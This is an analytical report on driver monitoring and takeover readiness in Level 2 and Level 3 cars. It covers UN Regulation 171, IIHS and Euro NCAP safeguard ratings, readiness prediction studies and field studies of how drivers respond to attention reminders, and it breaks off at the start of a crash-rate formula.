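The driver can take over without waiting for a request. She can switch the system off with a dedicated control, but the car must ensure that she is in control of the steering when she does. She can also override the system by turning the wheel firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. If she brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows down but keeps steering and issues a takeover request, because otherwise nobody would be steering.

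Once a takeover request has begun, the driver can take over by taking hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that she is attentive. The United Nations regulation requires the system to confirm at least one of three things: she is looking mainly at the road ahead, she is looking at the mirrors, or her head movements are mainly directed towards the driving. The manufacturer specifies how the system does this. The criteria set no minimum time for looking, and a driver who has checked only the mirrors can meet them.

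This is the closest the regulation comes to testing readiness, and a driver can bypass it by steering or braking. The force she needs to override the steering must depend partly on whether the system classifies her as attentive, so an inattentive driver may have to turn the wheel harder. But a strict test of attention might prevent an alert driver from taking control if the camera couldn't find her eyes. The regulation gives priority to the driver's control here, unless her input would itself create an imminent risk of collision, for example because she swerves towards a car alongside. The system may then weaken or ignore her input.

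When the Level 3 system switches off, the car is not allowed to drop automatically into Level 2. It can fade out its steering support, but the driver is otherwise driving manually. This makes mode confusion less likely, since she has no reason to think the car is still steering for her. But she also goes from doing none of the driving to doing all of it within seconds, so it matters how ready she is.

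### Estimating readiness

To estimate readiness, researchers film drivers, extract features such as gaze and hand position from each frame, and train a model to turn a few seconds of these features into a score. The model learns from examples labeled with the correct answer, but no instrument can measure a driver's true readiness, so researchers train it to predict a substitute. They have used observers' opinions of the driver's readiness, the driver's knowledge of the traffic, and her performance in an actual takeover.

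In *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*, Deo and Trivedi (2018) used opinions to judge whether drivers were ready to take over. They filmed 11 drivers on Californian freeways in a Tesla Model S that was controlling its own steering and speed. They call the car conditionally autonomous, but its Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the drivers were supposed to supervise it. In practice, some sipped drinks, gestured, or used a phone or tablet.

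The recordings yielded 260 clips of 30 seconds each, a little over two hours in all. Five people who knew Autopilot watched video of the drivers' bodies and feet, and rated the drivers' readiness to take over on a scale of 1 to 5 for every two seconds of video. All five rated 20 of the clips, and two people rated each of the others.

Some raters were stricter than others. One rarely gave more than 3, while another gave mostly 3 to 5. Deo and Trivedi corrected for this by replacing each score with the average of all raters' scores at the same percentile. They then measured how well the raters agreed, using the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the clips:

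agreement = *C* ÷ (*C* + *R* + *E*)

Here *C* is the variance between clips, *R* the variance due to the raters' strictness, and *E* the remaining random variance. On the clips that all five people rated, the correction raised agreement from 0.42 to 0.58, which is moderate. The average of several ratings is more reliable than a single rating because individual quirks partly cancel out. Reliability was 0.87 for the average of five ratings and 0.77 for the clips with only two ratings. The averaged and smoothed ratings form the Observable Readiness Index.

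The model predicted this index from camera and sensor data. For each video frame, at 30 frames per second, existing neural networks identified which of nine zones the driver was looking at, what her hands were doing and holding, and how she was sitting. Infrared sensors measured how far her foot was from the pedals. A further network processed the last two seconds of this data in sequence. It could give some frames more weight than others, so that half a second on the phone counted even if she looked vigilant the rest of the time. The table shows the average error, in points on the five-point scale, for clips from drives not used in training.

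| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Feet | 1.00 |
| Body posture | 0.82 |
| Gaze | 0.58 |
| Hands | 0.57 |
| Gaze and hands | 0.46 |
| All four | 0.45 |

Gaze and hand data provided nearly all the useful information, and combining them corrected errors that came from using either alone. In one clip, a driver held a water bottle while watching the road. The gaze-only model rated his readiness to take over too high, and the hands-only model rated it too low.

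An error of 0.45 means that the model imitates the raters fairly well. The study did not test whether drivers they rated highly could take over well, so it doesn't show that the raters were right. The raters also judged the driver from inside the car, but the difficulty of a takeover depends on the traffic outside as well.

*Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) also relied on opinions, but the only options were "ready" and "not ready". Thirty licensed drivers sat in a real Jaguar in the University of Leeds driving simulator and used tablets and phones during some of the drives. Three cameras filmed the face, the hands from over the shoulder, and the whole body from the side. Two experts labelled the final moment of each clip. The data set contained 1,620 videos, counting each camera separately.

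Driver-Net combines two analyses of the last 1.6 seconds. One network learns directly from the three video images, while another uses measurements of the head, hands and body. Head direction alone gave 43 percent accuracy, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Head, hands and body together gave 87 percent, and adding the image network raised this to 95.1 percent. The paper's abstract gives 95.8 percent, which matches the figure for precision in its tables, not the one for accuracy.

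Driver-Net's accuracy on the test videos is less impressive than it looks. According to the published counts, 654 of the 1,620 videos showed a ready driver, and about 613 of these were in the training set. Only about 41 of the 398 test videos therefore showed a ready driver, so a model that always answered "not ready" would have been right 90 percent of the time. Rezaei and Azarmi also ran a cross-validation, which tests the model on each fifth of the data in turn. Always answering "not ready" would score only 60 percent there, so Driver-Net's 95.4 percent is better evidence. However, they do not say whether clips of the same driver could appear in both the training and test sets. If they could, the model may do worse on drivers who were not in its training data.

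A bigger problem is that the label describes the driver about two seconds after a takeover request, and the model uses the 1.6 seconds before that moment. The model therefore seems to detect whether she has started to respond, which is easier than predicting whether she will. This could still be useful during a request, for instance by detecting that she is looking up and reaching for the wheel, but it is less useful for deciding beforehand how much time she will need.

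Labels based on what the driver knows are more relevant to a safe takeover. Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2021), in *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*, used data from 32 people who had watched short videos of motorway traffic, as seen from an automated car. After each video, participants rebuilt the scene by placing the other vehicles on the road and judging whether each was faster or slower than their own. The situation awareness score ran from 0 to 1 and gave equal weight to the number of vehicles, their positions and their speeds.

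A model that used only eye movements and pupil size predicted this score with an average error of about 0.1. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.72, so the predictions accounted for about half of the variation (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Some of this success may come from viewing time, because the videos lasted between 1 and 20 seconds, and people who watch for longer look at more things and also learn more. The participants sat at a monitor with a laboratory eye tracker and did not have to drive, and 29 of the 32 were men in their twenties. The method measures what people take in when they are already watching the traffic, whereas a driver who is reading when the request comes has not yet started watching.

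Takeover performance is the most direct label for readiness, but it is available only after the takeover. It is also hard to collect on real roads. Deo and Trivedi explain that such experiments stay in simulators because researchers would otherwise have to hand control to distracted drivers in dangerous situations. Zhou and colleagues describe a simulator study by Braunagel and colleagues in which looking at the road predicted readiness with only about 60 percent accuracy. A driver can look at the road without taking it in, or look away just after a thorough check.

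### How quickly and how well drivers take over

Takeover time is how long the driver needs to resume control after the car requests it. Takeover quality is how well she then drives, including whether she brakes smoothly, stays in her lane and avoids a collision. A driver can take over quickly but drive badly. In a simulator study by Gold and colleagues, summarised by Deo and Trivedi, drivers received a takeover request either 5 or 7 seconds before a hazard. Those given 5 seconds reacted faster but took over less well.

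One explanation is that drivers are physically ready before they are mentally ready. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who had been doing another task got back into position quickly, but took over significantly worse than drivers without a task. In another simulator study, drivers who took long, infrequent looks at a secondary task were slower to take over and more likely to crash than those who took short, frequent ones. A car could measure this glance pattern before asking the driver to take over, so it is a more practical sign of readiness than a single look at the road.

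The form of the request also affects how drivers respond. A light at the edge of the driver's vision can inform her while she is looking elsewhere, and Zhou and colleagues mention a study in which LED strips inside the car improved drivers' awareness by showing what the car would do next. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that requests combining light, sound and touch generally produce faster and more reliable takeovers than a single kind of signal. This supports the UN requirement to add a sound or vibration to the visual signal from the start.

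Azimi and colleagues tested how much a driver's activity before taking control matters compared with the hazard she then faces. In a simulator, 38 licensed drivers rode in automated mode while doing nothing, having a conversation, or performing a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the one two steps earlier. A recorded voice then asked them to take control, and they met either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there, or a crashed or stopped vehicle in the left lane. Each driver went through all six combinations of activity and hazard.

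The type of hazard affected drivers' responses much more than the secondary task did. Without a secondary task, drivers needed about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian, measured from their first use of the controls, but under 9 seconds to deal with the vehicle. They also braked harder for the pedestrian. On average, conversation changed the time needed for the pedestrian by less than half a second, and the memory task changed it by even less. These averages were uncertain by more than 2 seconds in either direction, so the study can't rule out a delay that would matter at motorway speed.

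These durations leave out the time between the request and the driver's first action, which takeover times usually include and in which a distracted driver might well be slower. A longer manoeuvre is also not necessarily a worse one. Timing ended when the driver had halted, changed lanes or passed the hazard, and stopping for a pedestrian can take longer than steering round a parked car. The pedestrian also came earlier in the experiment than the vehicle, so practice may explain part of the difference. Finally, both tasks left the driver's eyes free, but one reason people want a Level 3 car is to read. Azimi and colleagues cite evidence that reading leads to slower and less stable takeovers than listening does.

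The study also measured workload, skin conductance, heart rate and blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Unexpectedly, drivers rated their mental effort lower and had fewer sweat-gland responses with the memory task than with nothing to do. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for a possible request is a strain, or that drivers neglected the memory task to watch the road. They propose that future cars might give drivers a simple, structured task during automated driving to keep them in a steadier state. However, drivers with a task did not clear the hazards significantly faster, so there is little reason in these data to expect that such a task would improve takeovers.

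If the hazard affects a takeover as much as this experiment suggests, a readiness score based only on cameras inside the car will leave out much of what determines whether the driver can cope. The same driver may be ready to steer round a stationary car but not to respond to a pedestrian whose next step she has to guess. This contrast should be rare under the UN regulation, which confines Level 3 cars to roads closed to pedestrians, but merging traffic and roadworks also differ in how much the driver has to work out.

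A car could combine the two kinds of information, since it already has sensors pointing outwards. According to Deo and Trivedi, Braunagel and colleagues built a simulator model that combined the driver's gaze, her secondary activity and the complexity of the traffic situation. A car with a reliable estimate of this kind could issue its request earlier to a driver absorbed in a book, or slow down to give her more time. The United Nations regulation allows this, because it requires enough time for a safe takeover and sets no upper limit on the wait before a minimum-risk manoeuvre. But it doesn't require it, and its limits of 4 and 10 seconds are the same for an alert driver on an empty road as for a distracted one in heavy traffic.

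## Reminders, warnings and lockouts

A Level 2 driver is supposed to supervise the whole time, so the car has no planned moment for handing back the driving. When it detects signs that she has stopped supervising, it starts with an attention reminder, usually a message on the display. If she doesn't react, it adds a sound or a vibration and then makes the warning stronger. If she still doesn't react, it slows to a stop. It may also lock her out, so she can't switch the assistance on again during that trip.

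### The sequence in UN Regulation 171

The older UN rule on steering, Regulation 79, dealt only with whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. Carsten and colleagues report that in Britain in 2023, the car showed a visual warning after 15 seconds without a hand on the wheel, added a sound after another 15, and switched the steering assistance off after a further 30. In that minute a car at 130 km/h covers more than 2 km. Switching the assistance off is also a poor last step, because a driver who has ignored warnings for so long may be asleep or ill, which would leave nobody steering.

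UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". The original text, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires the car to monitor the driver's eyes as well as her hands, so a sensor in the wheel is no longer enough. The table shows the latest time for each step if the driver does nothing, counted from when she lets go of the wheel or looks away.

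| Step | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s, or 10 s if the car can confirm that she is watching the road | 5 s, normally with a sound or vibration |
| Stronger request, always with a sound or vibration | 15 s or 20 s | 8 s |
| Instruction to drive without assistance | None specified | 13 s |
| Car begins to bring itself to a stop | 25 s or 30 s | 18 s |

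These limits apply above 10 km/h. Manufacturers can design systems to act sooner, skip stages or give several warnings at once. At 130 km/h, a car that took the maximum time allowed would travel 181 metres before the first eyes-on request and 650 metres before it began to stop.

The 5-second limit is longer than the 3.5 seconds the EU distraction rule allows at that speed, so if the manufacturer suspends the EU warning during assisted driving (Section 2), a driver could get a later reminder with the assistance than without it. The car's steering and braking partly justify the delay, but she has to watch because the car can make mistakes in doing both.

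To end an eyes-on request, the driver has to look back at a relevant part of the scene for as long as the situation requires, and for at least 200 milliseconds. A driver who repeatedly looked at her phone for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds would have her eyes off the road 96 percent of the time without reaching the limit. The regulation requires manufacturers to address such repeated glances, for instance by requiring a longer look at the road or issuing the next request immediately, but it sets no figures.

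If the driver still doesn't respond, the car makes a controlled stop. On a motorway, a car that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to change lanes during this stop, moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder where possible and safe.

The compulsory lockout comes late. The manufacturer has to block the system for prolonged inattention, at least when this has made the car begin an emergency stop more than once. A driver can therefore ignore every warning until the car starts to stop, then take over and switch the assistance back on. After a second such episode, she loses the assistance only until she next starts the car.

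A lockout deters deliberate misuse because it takes away the assistance the driver wanted. It suits a drowsy driver less well, because she then has to do all the steering. Regulation 171 reduces this risk a little by requiring every car with a driver control assistance system to have automatic emergency braking and either a lane-departure warning or a function that keeps the car from drifting out of its lane.

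### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car starts

The original regulation left its paragraphs on hands-free driving and on manoeuvres started by the system blank, marked "reserved". A first set of amendments, the 01 series, filled them in. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), the amendments allowed approval of systems that start manoeuvres themselves or omit the hands-on requests. A notice from the United Nations (2025) records that they became binding on 26 September 2025, after six months in which no country applying the regulation objected.

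Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW then became the first manufacturer in Germany to gain approval for hands-free driving under the regulation. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, says this approval covers motorways, in combination with automated lane changes. Ford's BlueCruise is also approved for hands-free motorway driving, through a separate route in EU law, Article 39.

The 02 series goes further. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that it allows a car to carry out manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere, including in towns. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records the final adoption. DonanımHaber's Turkish-language report *Tesla FSD için Avrupa’da kritik aşamaya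 geçiliyor* (January 2026) expected the amendments to take effect in January 2027, which fits the usual six-month wait after adoption.

Letting the car start a manoeuvre changes what the driver has to do to stay in control. If the car proposes a lane change, nothing happens until she agrees, but if it starts the change itself, doing nothing counts as consent. The original regulation calls for at least 3 seconds' notice of a system-initiated manoeuvre where possible, and forbids the car to begin one while it is warning her about inattention. At 130 km/h, the car travels 108 metres in 3 seconds. In that time she has to notice the message, check the mirror and intervene if the car has missed something.

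Some governments had doubts about the amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* includes the minutes of the UN working party that prepared them. In January 2026 China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them again, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series adds new uses and isn't meant to correct safety deficiencies. The reply explains why the amendments came so often but doesn't include the evidence the two countries had asked for. Norway welcomed the improved rules on driver monitoring but feared that the extensions brought Level 2 too close to automated driving. Britain and Japan later called for a pause in the work, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach*.

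The working party nevertheless sent further changes to a vote in November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), one proposal would let cars omit hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. These must have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between the two directions, and no junctions, pedestrian crossings or railway crossings at road level. Norway asked what the safety benefit would be.

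ETSC's main objection is that, without hands-on requests, the car relies on checking that the driver is looking ahead, which can't show whether she is paying attention to the road (Section 2). The introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges this limitation. *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, by ETSC's automation specialist Frank Mütze, calls for both functions to be banned at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe.

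RDW takes the opposite view of monitoring. In April 2026 it gave provisional approval to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) says the system's functions appear to go beyond even the 02 series. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* argues that continuous, strict monitoring makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance, and says RDW tested it for more than 18 months. For this argument to hold, the monitoring has to offset the extra trust that drivers place in a more capable car. Regulation 171's introduction warns that drivers tend to supervise a system less closely the better it is. EU member states may vote on the Tesla system on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

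### The first IIHS ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, rates the safeguards in Level 2 cars. It published its first results in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (March 2024). Of the 14 systems it rated, none was good, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor.

IIHS engineers ran repeated trials, on a closed track where possible. For tests that needed public roads, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and watched the traffic. The engineers blocked the monitoring camera's lens, covered the driver's face, had the driver look down, and had the driver take both hands off the wheel. For hands-free systems, the driver also held a foam block about the size of a phone. In each case, the system should not switch on, or should issue an alert if it was already on.

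| Area | Requirement | Systems that met all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | React to each of the conditions above | None |
| Reminders | Alert two senses within 10 s; add a third kind of alert or start slowing before 20 s | Lexus Teammate, both Ford systems, GM Super Cruise |
| Emergency | Start slowing within 35 s, call for help, and lock the driver out for the rest of the drive | GM Super Cruise |
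| Safety features | Work only with the seat belt fastened and with emergency braking and lane-departure prevention on | Lexus Teammate, GM Super Cruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 |

Ford's systems came closest on monitoring. They reacted at once to a covered face or lens but didn't detect that the driver's hands were busy. BMW's system did not react to a covered face or lens, and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class had no monitoring camera, but both detected when the driver let go of the wheel.

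The reminders differed widely. When the test driver in the Lexus LS looked away and held the block in both hands, Teammate gave a visual and audible alert after 4 seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems did not alert the driver through more than one sense within 15 seconds. Three systems took no emergency action however long the driver ignored the alerts, including the other assistance system available on the same Lexus.

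Other requirements keep the driver involved in decisions. The driver should start or confirm every lane change. After a stop in traffic, the car should not move off by itself if the driver is looking away or if more than two minutes have passed. Lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, should stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections. Super Cruise did not meet the requirements on lane changes and steering corrections, which may help explain why a GMC Sierra with the best emergency procedure in the test was rated only marginal.

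IIHS gives a driver who looks away 35 seconds before the car must start to slow, compared with 18 under Regulation 171. It is stricter about lockouts, which it says should follow the first ignored emergency escalation. The two are moving apart on lane changes, because the 02 series of Regulation 171 allows a car to overtake unprompted, and a car that does so would fail the IIHS requirement.

The ratings measure design, and IIHS chose the requirements and their weights by judgement, so a better rating doesn't prove that a car crashes less. The ratings also go out of date quickly. IIHS rated both Tesla systems on software from before a recall in December 2023, and it expected manufacturers to fix some faults with software updates.

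### How Euro NCAP scores the response

Section 2 gives Euro NCAP's figures for detection and false alerts, but Euro NCAP also scores the car's response. Its *Driver Status Monitoring* (2022) sets out the scheme applied from January 2023, with separate scores for warning the driver and for intervening.

The car earns the warning score for distraction if, at 20 km/h or more, it alerts the driver as soon as it classifies her as distracted, using a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. To earn the intervention score, it can brake gently straight away or make its forward-collision warning more sensitive within a second of her looking away. Manufacturers may also propose another intervention. A drowsy driver gets the same kind of warning, and the car makes its collision and lane-departure warnings more sensitive. If the driver is unresponsive, the car must start warning her within a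 second of classifying her as unresponsive and then perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

Unlike the escalating reminders in Regulation 171, the sensitive collision warning doesn't interrupt a driver who glances away on an empty road. But if the car in front brakes, it warns her earlier than it would an attentive driver, giving her time to look up and understand what is happening. This avoids many pointless alerts, though it protects her only from hazards the car can detect.

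The scheme also asks manufacturers to show that the monitoring is on at the start of every journey, and to state how many steps it takes to switch it off. These scores apply to driver monitoring in general. Euro NCAP grades motorway assistance separately, and its *Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020) includes driver engagement in that grading, under headings such as consumer information and system status.

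### Eyes or hands, sound or vibration, sooner or later

A hand on the wheel doesn't prove that a driver is paying attention, but Carsten and colleagues' argument about hands-free systems (Section 1) implies that requiring drivers to keep a hand there may help them stay attentive. It also saves the time needed to reach for the wheel. Gaze is a better indicator of whether a driver is ready to respond, because she can't respond to something she hasn't seen.

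Hand and gaze monitoring fail in different situations, which is a good reason to use both. A hand check misses a driver who texts with one hand on the wheel, and a gaze check misses one who watches the road while holding a sandwich in both hands. IIHS accepts hands-free driving if the driver's hands are ready to grab the wheel, but its foam-block test shows how hard it is for cars to check this.

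A reminder on the display reaches only a driver who is already looking that way. Some manufacturers put lights where she is more likely to notice them. Carsten and colleagues show a Cadillac LED strip that flashes red and a Tesla centre screen that flashes blue. A sound works wherever she is looking, but loud music can mask it, and a deaf driver won't hear it. Passengers who hear it will also know that she wasn't watching, which may shame her into paying attention or encourage her to turn the system off.

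Vibration is more private than sound, but the driver has to be touching the part that vibrates. A vibrating steering wheel can't prompt a driver who has let go of it to put her hands back, but a vibrating seat can. So can a short pulse of the brakes, which she feels whatever her eyes and hands are doing, though the driver behind suddenly sees brake lights. Nissan's hands-on system used a brake pulse as its third alert, about 21 seconds after the driver disengaged. Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer chooses between sound and vibration. Either can fail for a particular driver, so adding alerts for other senses one after another, as IIHS requires, seems safer than making a single signal stronger.

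Alerting the driver sooner means flagging more harmless glances (Section 2). Escalation reduces this problem because the car can start with a mild signal and save the unpleasant ones for lapses that continue. This works only if drivers can tolerate the first signal and the later ones follow quickly. Under the old timings in Regulation 79, the later signals came too slowly.

### Steering without switching the system off

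When a driver nudges the wheel to leave more room while passing a lorry, some cars keep lane centring on and let her choose her position within the lane, which IIHS calls cooperative steering. Other cars switch lane centring off. Regulation 171 lets the manufacturer choose either design, but it requires the driver's steering to take priority and limits the force she needs to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag.

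To find out whether this affects drivers, Alexandra Mueller of IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used Level 2 systems. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports the results. Ford's and Nissan's systems were cooperative, while General Motors' and Tesla's were not. Each group included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so hands-free operation alone is unlikely to explain the results.

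The owners watched videos from the driver's viewpoint in a car of their own make, with the assistance on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup whose trailer kept its left wheels on the lane line, and in the third, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane. After each video, the owners said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

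| Scenario | Would steer to one side | Would keep hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | Similar |
| Steady pickup | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving pickup | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

The figures for owners of cooperative systems are relative to those for owners of non-cooperative systems, so the practical difference depends on how many of the latter would keep their hands off the wheel. If half of the owners of non-cooperative systems said they would do so beside the weaving pickup, a figure 48 percent lower would be about a quarter. If only a tenth said so, it would be about a twentieth.

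Mueller suggests that people hesitate to steer when they know they will have to reactivate the system each time. This is plausible, particularly for Tesla's Autopilot, which drivers have to switch back on themselves. However, owners chose their cars and each group included only two makes, so the difference in willingness to steer may come from the kind of people who buy a Tesla or a Ford. The difference was largest on the clear road, where there was nothing to avoid, which fits a difference in habits at least as well as a difference in response to danger.

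People's predictions of what they would do are also weak evidence of what they do. The owners were in no danger, and they could tell from the question that using their hands was an option. Some probably gave the answer they thought a responsible driver should give, although this would distort the comparison only if it were more common in one group. A more serious problem is that everyone had seen the pickup in the videos. On the road, a driver reading a message may not notice it until she is alongside, when being willing to steer makes no difference.

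The survey also tested what owners knew about their systems, rather than what they intended to do. Mueller showed them a video of a gentle move from one side of the lane to the other and asked how their own car would react. Most thought the system would stay on and keep helping, including owners of cars in which it would not. In a General Motors car, this move suspends lane centring until the driver has returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes for a little longer. If she relaxes her grip too early because she thinks the car is steering, neither she nor the system is controlling the steering.

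## What driver monitoring has changed on the road

Mueller's survey relied on owners' predictions of what they would do at the wheel, but two field studies recorded drivers' behavior over a month. IIHS ran both field studies with AgeLab, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and reports the results in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

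### Four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist

In the first study, researchers gave 29 volunteers a 2017 Volvo S90 to drive for four weeks. Its Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, required hands on the wheel. The researchers compared how often drivers ate, groomed themselves, used electronics or did similar things on motorways with the system on and off.

The cars received two software updates during the three years of data collection, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups.

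| Software | Distraction compared with unassisted driving | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Higher | Rose in the second half |
| Improved lane centring | Higher | Rose in the second half |
| Improved lane centring and reminders | Higher | About level, at over 30% of the time |

Drivers in all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist on, whether they used it often or hardly at all. This is the study's most reliable result, because the same people drove with and without the system. But the system may not have caused all of the extra distraction, since drivers chose when to switch it on, and some may have done so to eat or answer a message.

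The effect of the new reminders is much less clear. Distraction didn't grow over the month in the third group, which had them, so they may have kept drivers from becoming more careless. But this group was already distracted for almost a third of the time. The researchers had also begun to recruit only people who drove a lot on motorways, so the group differed from the others in its driving habits as well as its software. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said he couldn't be sure that the updates explained the differences. Each group also had only about ten people, so two habitual phone users could shift the average.

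### Fourteen newcomers to Autopilot

The second study examined the reminders themselves. Fourteen people who had never used a Level 2 system drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through a torque sensor in the steering wheel. Its reminders could escalate until the car stopped and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half the time, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers responded within about three seconds on average. Only 72 warnings, or 2 percent, escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

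Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 percent, while the rate of escalations fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned to respond promptly to reminders but not to avoid triggering them. They looked away, did other things and had both hands off the wheel more than they had at first, both during reminders and in the 10 seconds before and after. They also let go of the wheel sooner after a reminder stopped.

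The average reminder became about half a second shorter after the first week. If it went from 3 seconds to 2.5, drivers in the fourth week had a reminder showing for about 5 percent more of the distance they drove (1.26 × 2.5 ÷ 3 = 1.05). A manufacturer that counted only escalations would miss this possible increase and conclude that its monitoring was working very well.

It is unclear whether this made their driving more dangerous. IIHS cites research in which the odds of a crash grew with the length of a lapse in attention, so many short lapses may be safer than a few long ones. But lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use. Mueller, who also led this study, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that cars need better safeguards to ensure that drivers pay more attention as a result.

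A study of 14 people can show that drivers adapt in this way, but it is too small to show how common this is. Autopilot locked out four of the 14, or 29 percent. Even if the 14 had been a random sample of new users, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 8 to 58 percent. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. All the drivers had reminders, so the study can't show how they would have driven without any. The results also come from a sensor in the steering wheel and may not apply to a camera that tracks the driver's eyes.

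### What Subaru owners report

Most American cars with a driver-facing camera monitor the driver only during assisted driving. Subaru's DriverFocus also works during manual driving. In *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) surveyed 3,475 owners of cars with the system.

Of these owners, 87 percent said they had the system on for most or all drives, and 70 percent wanted it on their next car. These figures probably overstate the system's popularity. Subaru emailed 200,000 owners, and only 1.7 percent completed the survey. More than two-thirds of respondents were over 60, and older people are less likely to drive while distracted or drowsy, so they may get fewer alerts. The system also normally turns on when the car starts, so some owners may have left it on by default.

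Nearly all surveyed users (97 percent) had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and 28 percent had received at least ten. Among those who had received one, 43 percent felt that most or all of the alerts had come when they were not distracted. When asked what they had been doing at the time, 52 percent mentioned changing lanes, 37 percent using the navigation, radio or climate controls, and 24 percent looking at the instruments.

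Cox and colleagues argue that most of these alerts were correct. DriverFocus suppresses distraction alerts while the indicator is on, so they suspect that many of the drivers changing lanes hadn't signalled. Some alerts do look like errors. Of the 595 drivers who said they had rarely or never been looking away, 31 percent had been shifting in their seats. But much of the disagreement is about what counts as distraction. A driver who glances at the radio on an empty road may feel in control and count the alert as false, even if the camera measured her gaze correctly.

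Just over a third of users had received a drowsiness alert. Of these, 81 percent had received one when they didn't feel drowsy, and 12 percent when they were about to fall asleep. A high share of false alerts is normal when the condition being detected is rare (Section 2), and one correct alert to a driver who is falling asleep may justify many false ones.

The alerts annoyed 44 percent of all respondents and 67 percent of those who used the system only sometimes or less. Owners who had turned the system off in their settings most often complained of too many alerts. These owners may need it most, because drivers who are often distracted get more alerts. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) suggests making these alerts escalate too, with a vibration first and sound later.

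Owners' views of the benefit are hard to interpret. Sixty-four percent of users said the system encouraged them to drive more safely, but only 43 percent said they looked away from the road less. At least a fifth therefore reported the first effect without the second. Nineteen percent believed an alert had helped them avoid a crash, but a driver who looks up and brakes after an alert can't know whether she would have looked up anyway. Insurance claims could provide a check, since DriverFocus was standard on some versions of these cars and optional on others, though the versions may also differ in their other equipment and in who buys them.

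### Insurance claims and police reports

IIHS (2024) describes two analyses of insurance and police crash records for the same Nissan and BMW vehicles. The first, by its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), used data from insurers that cover 85 percent of private passenger vehicles in the United States. The table shows how claims for damage to other people's vehicles compared with those for cars that had none of these features.

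| Features | Nissan Rogue, 2017–19 | BMW and Mini, 2013–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 8% fewer | 13% fewer |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | No further benefit | 25% fewer |
| The same, plus lane centring (Level 2) | No further benefit | No significant further benefit |

Claims data include many minor collisions at low speeds, when drivers seldom use Level 2, so a benefit on motorways could be hard to detect in them. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked for such a benefit in police reports from 17 states. She considered only the types of crash that Level 2 might prevent and separated motorways from other roads.

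Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, seemed at first to have a benefit. Rogues with the system ran into the vehicle ahead 62 percent less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. For Rogues with every feature except lane centring, the reduction was 54 percent. The Level 2 cars therefore had about 17 percent fewer of these crashes than the cars that lacked only lane centring (0.38 ÷ 0.46 = 0.83).

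But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. It was also greatest in the dark, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. Headlights, or differences between the people who bought the cars, probably explain much of the gap. The BMWs with Level 2 also had better emergency braking, so Cicchino could examine only crashes in which the car left its lane, and she found no significant effect on those.

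Neither analysis can isolate the effect of monitoring. As a rough approximation, the change in a car's total crashes is

change ≈ *f* × (*a* + *m*)

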